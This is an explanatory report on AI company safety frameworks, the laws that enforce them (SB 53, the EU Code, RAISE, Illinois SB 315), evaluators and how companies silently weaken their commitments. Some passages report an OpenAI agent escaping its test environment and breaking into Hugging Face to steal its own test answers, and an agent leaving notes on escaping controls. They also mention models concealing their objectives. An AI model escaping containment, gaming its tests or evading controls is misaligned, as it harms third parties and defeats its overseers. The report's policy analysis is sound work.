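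Anthropic also said that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into its successors. The models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, is the core of Anthropic's business plan. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also found that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

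In September, however, Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down and written that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic only wants AI to speed up research that people still control. The speed limit in the November essay is meant to prevent *full* self-improvement. But if the company expects to lose unless it automates its research, it has a strong commercial reason to reduce human involvement whenever supervision slows the work.

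Investors can't hold Anthropic to any of these warnings, because a risk factor describes what could go wrong with an investment and doesn't oblige the company to do anything about it. A company that warns it may delay products for safety reasons hasn't broken a promise if it never does. If it does delay them, the warning makes it harder for shareholders who lose money to argue that the company misled them.

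The State of AI argues that the warnings still deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier statements. Talking about existential risk used to have little downside for the company and helped its brand, whereas management is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. This liability is a good reason to believe the statements about how Anthropic already uses its models, but a weaker reason to think that Anthropic considers every listed danger likely, because investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much.

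Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal structure that gives the company some room to put safety first. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model sooner. But the law lets managers decide how to strike this balance, and doesn't require them to always put safety first.

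Anthropic can also afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and was earning more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if its sales keep growing quickly. A six-week delay would hardly affect its ability to pay, but a delay of a year or two might.

Not For Private Gain reports that when OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety decisions, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. The group argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must therefore answer for what happened in July.

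### Should a company slow down alone?

Most of these pledges are conditional on other companies slowing down too. The usual argument for this condition is that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence, while its competitors build the same dangerous systems anyway. A table with two companies, A and B, illustrates the problem using invented numbers, where higher is better.

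| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down.

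Now suppose each company promises to slow down as long as the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. A can no longer get 4, because B will start racing again as soon as A does. A has to choose between 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, so it slows down. This only works if the companies can check on each other, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement.

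If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep racing without breaking the promise, because each is still waiting for the other. The promise needs a starting point, such as "we will both slow down on 1 March if we have both signed by 1 February". Neither Amodei's second step nor OpenAI's shared limits included one.

Acting first may also change what competitors do. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth speeding up the race.

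OpenAI's two pauses in August and September 2026 test the table in practice. The company's competitors didn't stop. Google, for instance, gave Gemini 4 Argon to its first outside users on 30 September, during the second pause. So far this fits the argument for conditional pledges.

The cost to OpenAI is less clear. The company says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" but doesn't appear to have put a figure on it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which included the first pause and most of the second. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its own delay either. Its newly listed shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, according to Parekh, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also linked the rise to the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors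 may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

For a pause of a few weeks, then, A's payoff from slowing down alone is probably closer to 0.9 than to 0, but it would fall as the pause got longer. Amodei thinks six weeks is a lot because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that estimate, a company that paused alone for the year or two he hopes for would fall far behind, so it would need some kind of agreement with its competitors first.

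The table also leaves out the harm that a company's own models can do. OpenAI paused in September because its containment had failed, and it would have had the same problem even if every competitor had stopped too. Repairs like this are worth making without an agreement between companies. Anthropic seems to have accepted this by 30 November, when it delayed its next model to improve its security. Five weeks earlier, it had filed a prospectus in which, on Mowshowitz's reading, it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

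## Laws and outside evaluators that check company plans

Until 2026, a company that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed this in January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. The European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules in August, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require a company to write its own rules, publish or file them, and follow them. None sets a test that a model must pass, so the laws' effect depends a good deal on what the company chose to write.

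### Duties before and after a launch

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside testers, which they can do in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

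In 2025 Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late and explained that the release was experimental. SB 53 leaves much less room for that explanation, because a company deploys a model as soon as it lets outsiders use it, whatever it calls the release. There is an exception for access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and it could matter for limited previews. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026, and its list dates the model card 13 October. If the defenders were mainly using Argon to protect their systems, a report was due on 30 September. If they were mainly helping Google evaluate it, the report could wait. (The date on Google's list may also be that of an update to an earlier card.)

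SB 53 is looser about changes to the framework, giving a company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a literal reading, a company could drop a release condition on 1 March, launch on 2 March a model that would have failed it, and announce the change on 31 March. The launch report would have to describe the steps the company took under its framework, which might reveal the change sooner.

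The state also receives information about models that only the company's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles SB 53. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment in March 2026 replaced that text. It also made revenue the test for which companies count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban but prohibits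 a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

| Law | Duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Changes and reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
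| California, SB 53 | Publish a report on each new model | At or before deployment | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, as set out in its Code | Give the AI Office the full framework | Within 5 business days of confirming it, which must happen at least 2 weeks before launch | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
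| EU AI Act, as set out in its Code | Give the AI Office a Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act, as set out in its Code | Report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above | As above |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework, follow it and report on each new model | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
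| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As above | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents | At or before deployment; incidents as in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it and have an independent audit every year | Publish the audit within 30 days of receiving it | As above | 1 January 2028 |

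The American fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

### What the European Code adds

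The AI Act sets general duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a company can meet them. Companies that choose to sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it isn't conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice. The duties began on 2 August 2025 and, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), would become enforceable a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

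The Code comes closer than the American laws to linking a company's product plan to its safety plan. A company must outline in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in ability, and which new safeguards it plans to add. It must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have already reached.

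Together these form a rough joint roadmap, but companies send the full version only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also treats information about future plans as "subject to change", as Microsoft does with its Copilot roadmap.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. This is a release condition, but the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The condition also covers some later changes. If a company plans to give an existing model new tools that materially undermine its earlier safety argument, it must finish a new assessment before customers get them. Under SB 53, a company must publish a new report for a "substantially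 modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

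The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the documents to stay on its premises and forbid note-taking. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

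The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. If a company promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test and then releases one anyway, the auditor should report a material deviation, along with the company's explanation. If the framework contains no such test, the auditor has no deviation to report, however dangerous the model is. The audit is also too infrequent to influence most launches. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable to the public between June and November 2026.

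Critics doubted that anyone was qualified to be an auditor. When the bill was in committee, John Curran, a Republican senator, saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming one, according to the news site Capitol Wolf. Legislators then added a requirement that auditors demonstrate competence, and Curran became a co-sponsor. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. At this stage, Anthropic and others suggested changes to the bill, and legislators moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The extra year may give auditors time to agree on standards.

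### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the European Code. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy.

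A company can have ordinary reasons to write a separate document for legal compliance. Both laws apply only to models above a certain size and have their own definitions of serious risk, and OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to be free of those limits. The legal duties overlap enough for one document to cover both laws, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws on both the Code and SB 53. A separate legal document also lets a company keep ambitious targets in its voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing them.

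However, a company can put its strictest promises in a document that carries no fines. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for cyber risk. Its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the highest tier of cyber risk in almost the same words but leaves out that promise. There, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, which it does not quantify.

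OpenAI made this split ten weeks before it warned that Astra might be Critical. It then continued some of the work on Astra, arguably breaking a promise that was not in the document it had designated for SB 53.

The voluntary framework may still have some legal force. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a court might read them together. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including those outside the designated framework. A company that kept advertising a voluntary promise it had secretly abandoned could therefore be breaking the law. It can avoid this by dropping the promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

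### The Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal document, so the dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. The group said that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have them in place.

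OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests and experts indicated that this model did not. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

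OpenAI's caution in rating the model High counts in its favour, and it disclosed its interpretation on launch day. But a company's release condition should be clear before the company applies it. If the system card changed the rule, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only explained the rule, OpenAI had to show that the explanation fitted the original wording. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might not be a defence.

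Only California's attorney general can sue over this. The office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no lawsuit seems to have become public by early December. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning the same safeguard again in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face attack

Fifteen state attorneys general responded to that attack in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The signatories included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not those of California, New York or Illinois. They wrote that OpenAI's agent had been trying to steal the answers to its own test. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block risky hacking, and it didn't know the agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general also cited press reports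 that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's controls.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no one was reported hurt in July. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether each part of that definition applies. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

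The European Code has a clearer rule, which requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. But the five days start only when the company finds out, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

The attorneys general therefore relied on other laws, and wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its case for rating Astra as Critical depended heavily on them. A long ban would have prevented accidents during testing, but it would also have kept the company from learning what its models could do. Requiring OpenAI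 to run the tests in a more secure environment addresses the danger more directly.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

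The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, was apparently already on sale, so that argument looks weaker for it than for a model that exists only in the laboratory. The attack also happened before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI may dispute whether it can be punished for what it did in July.

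### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators mostly rely on what a company tells them, but evaluators embedded in the company can look for themselves. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six members of METR's staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

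OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations it chose are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that examines the inner workings of models). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

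Neither company appears to have given its evaluators the power to stop a release. Evaluators can still influence one by warning staff and directors before the decision, or by warning the public if they publish in time. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, so a report held back for a month would have appeared after the launch.

The evaluators could still check claims that outsiders have had to take on trust, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring works as well as the company says. They won't catch everything, since Anthropic's own employees, with at least as much access as METR has now, overlooked the gap in its bioweapon classifiers for eleven months. But METR's staff are freer than Anthropic's employees to publish such a failure and have less reason to keep quiet about it.

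METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare their practices, but both companies may also miss whatever it misses. Its staff probably have less legal protection than the people they work beside, because SB 53 bans retaliation against a developer's employees who manage these risks, and METR's staff aren't employees of either company. The European Code's description of a healthy company culture includes not retaliating against anyone who passes on information from work they did for the company, which could cover an evaluator.

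Both arrangements are voluntary, and Amodei has called for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would partly do this. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the government would license outside verifiers, and the largest developers would have to retain one continuously. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules.

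## Twelve safety frameworks compared, and how they were revised

Since the new laws mostly hold companies to their own written rules, it matters how strict those rules are and how easily companies can change them.

In December 2025, METR counted which elements appear in the twelve published frameworks. Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting a model's development, and all twelve have some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. A count like this can make the frameworks look more similar than they are, because it treats a vague sentence the same as a detailed procedure. For example, METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a deployment, but researchers who graded how clearly each company had set out such decisions gave xAI 10 per cent.

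### How SaferAI scores a framework

Those researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions:

- Risk identification: how the company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
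- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that the risk is too high.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits the process.

For each criterion, a company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. It scores 0 if its framework never mentions the subject and 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". A company's score on each dimension is a weighted average of its criterion scores. For example, if a dimension had two criteria, with weights of 3 and 1, a company with 50 per cent on the first and 10 per cent on the second would score (3 × 50 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 40 per cent. The overall score is the simple average of the four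 dimensions, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 give it an overall score of 34.

The table shows every company's scores as percentages. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing text for each criterion.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
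| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
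| Peer ceiling | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 | 54 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have managed serious risks for decades. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison. A typical company could triple its score using only clauses that other companies have already published, so many of the gaps are probably a matter of choice. Stelling and colleagues caution that companies with weaker models may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

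The companies' median scores are highest for treatment and lowest for identification, but only five points separate the two. The peer ceilings differ much more, from 75 per cent for governance to 39 per cent for analysis and evaluation. A company can copy a bank's risk committee or internal auditor, but nobody has an equally well-tested way to decide how much risk from an AI model is too much.

Most companies have written down how they will decide whether to release a model without saying what result would stop a release. This helps explain why so many release conditions have no pass mark. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and six of those scored 75 per cent. But none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.

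### What the scores leave out

The scores rate only the written framework, so a careful company with a thin framework can score worse than a careless company with a well-written one. The researchers also check only whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having them.

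Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a clause deserves 25 or 50 per cent, so SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from before the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's first-place ranking therefore does not apply to its current policy, which is five versions newer.

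### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. It grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence until 3 June from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered.

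Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous winter.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in rank | Safety framework grade, winter to summer |
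|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 1st, unchanged | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2nd, unchanged | C+, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 3rd, unchanged | C+ to C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 6th to 4th | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | 5th, unchanged | D-, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 8th to 6th | F to D- |
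| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 4th to 7th | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | 7th to 8th | F, unchanged |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | New, 9th | F |

Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to below the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the winter, only 0.07 points separated the companies in fourth, fifth and sixth place, so Meta needed only a small gain to move up. xAI's fall of 0.52 points is more significant. Its grades dropped in four domains, including governance, where it went from a D to an F. For the first time, it also did not answer the survey.

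The Index relies on expert judgement much more than SaferAI does. Its reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators, so one could give most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute publishes some of their comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half a D. A new reviewer also joined for the summer edition, which could shift a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing.

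Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after the company dropped its promise to pause, although one reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Perhaps the other reviewers gave more weight to the new Risk Reports and the outside reviews of them, which the institute mentions among the framework's strengths, but the published grades don't show whether they did.

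SaferAI and the Index aren't fully independent either. For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. Among the five companies they both cover, both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta comes third. Their marks differ much more, with Anthropic getting about a third of the available points from SaferAI and a B- from the Index, so the rankings are more informative than the marks.

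The reviewers also saw no procedure at xAI that connects crossed thresholds to deployment decisions. Without one, its thresholds would be "effectively non-binding".

### How to count an unannounced change

Six of the twelve companies have published new versions of their safety frameworks since SaferAI scored them, according to the documents collected in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which studies these changes. A company that loosens a rule may explain the change in a changelog or blog post, or it may publish only the new text, leaving readers to compare versions and find the difference themselves.

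To measure how often readers are left to do this, Zhu breaks each version into individual commitments and looks for the matching commitment in the next version. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the promise is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. Zhu then reads the company's own account of the revision and puts each material change into one of three groups:

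- **Announced:** someone who read only the account would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. In April 2026, for example, Meta's changelog stated that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but leaves out the direction or substance of the change. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. Its threshold for automated research had been AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version has no number and refers only to "historical rates".
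- **Silent:** the account doesn't mention the change. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader couldn't identify from the account. It has a strict and a lenient form:

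Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Anthropic's update of the RSP from version 3.0 to 3.1, in April 2026, is a small example. The company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, so a reader could find all the changes and the rate was zero. Zhu also calculated what the rate would have been if a reader had only the short entry on Anthropic's policy page and the short changelog inside the policy.

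Of the 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. Anthropic had called the changes "mostly clarificatory". It announced three of the five in the two texts. It partly announced a fourth, mentioning in the changelog that it had changed how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not explaining what changed. It didn't mention the fifth in either text, a change to the comparison that determines which internal models a Risk Report must cover. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced one, is 40 per cent, and the lenient rate, which excludes it, is 20 per cent.

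### What the companies left unannounced

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64 per cent if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 per cent if they are not (the lenient rate).

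| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
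| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The exclusions affect the overall rate in both directions. xAI isn't in the table because it explained none of its four revisions. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent. But the calculation also leaves out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, which were the easiest for readers to follow.

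A long explanation doesn't necessarily make it clear what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, yet readers couldn't identify 58 of the 86 material changes from it. One change missing from the account removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Microsoft's 291-word account was even less informative.

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments, and in 75 per cent of them the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If they all counted as improvements, the share would fall to 48 per cent. Zhu's 75 per cent also includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the figure is 70 per cent.

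The companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict rule, 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient rule, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So the companies were about as likely to leave out a weakening completely as a strengthening, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they did mention.

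### A pass mark that disappeared

One of the lost commitments was a numerical release condition, which was also missing when Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released Astra. In its December 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it would deploy a system only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 it replaced this, without publishing an explanation, with a general promise to determine whether each risk is "acceptable", allowing for a margin of safety.

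The old limit was very lenient, since a model that was dishonest in 49 out of 100 cases would have passed. But anyone with the test and access to the model could check whether it met the limit, while nobody outside xAI can check whether the company finds a risk acceptable.

xAI had done something similar the year before. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version in August didn't. Grok 4, which came out between the two, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

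A company can also replace a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless corrections. The exception was Meta's framework, which the company had replaced by late March 2025 with a file of the same name. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the current frontier, while the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

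### How reliable the coding is

Language models did much of Zhu's coding. Claude Fable 5.1 assisted with the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Zhu decided the disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude, so independent human coding would be especially useful.

The models mostly agreed on whether a commitment had changed, but agreed less on how well the company had announced the change. On a sample of changes, two other Claude models agreed with the final coding 76 per cent of the time about whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Adjusted for chance, that agreement is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Between an earlier round of coding and the final one, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent and the strict rate from 67 to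 64 per cent.

The rates also depend on what counts as one change. If a company rewrites a section with ten commitments and describes the rewrite only in general terms, Zhu can count ten unannounced changes. Counting by section instead gives a strict rate of 49 per cent and a lenient rate of 20 per cent. Readers probably miss between half and two thirds of the changes, but comparisons between individual companies are less reliable.

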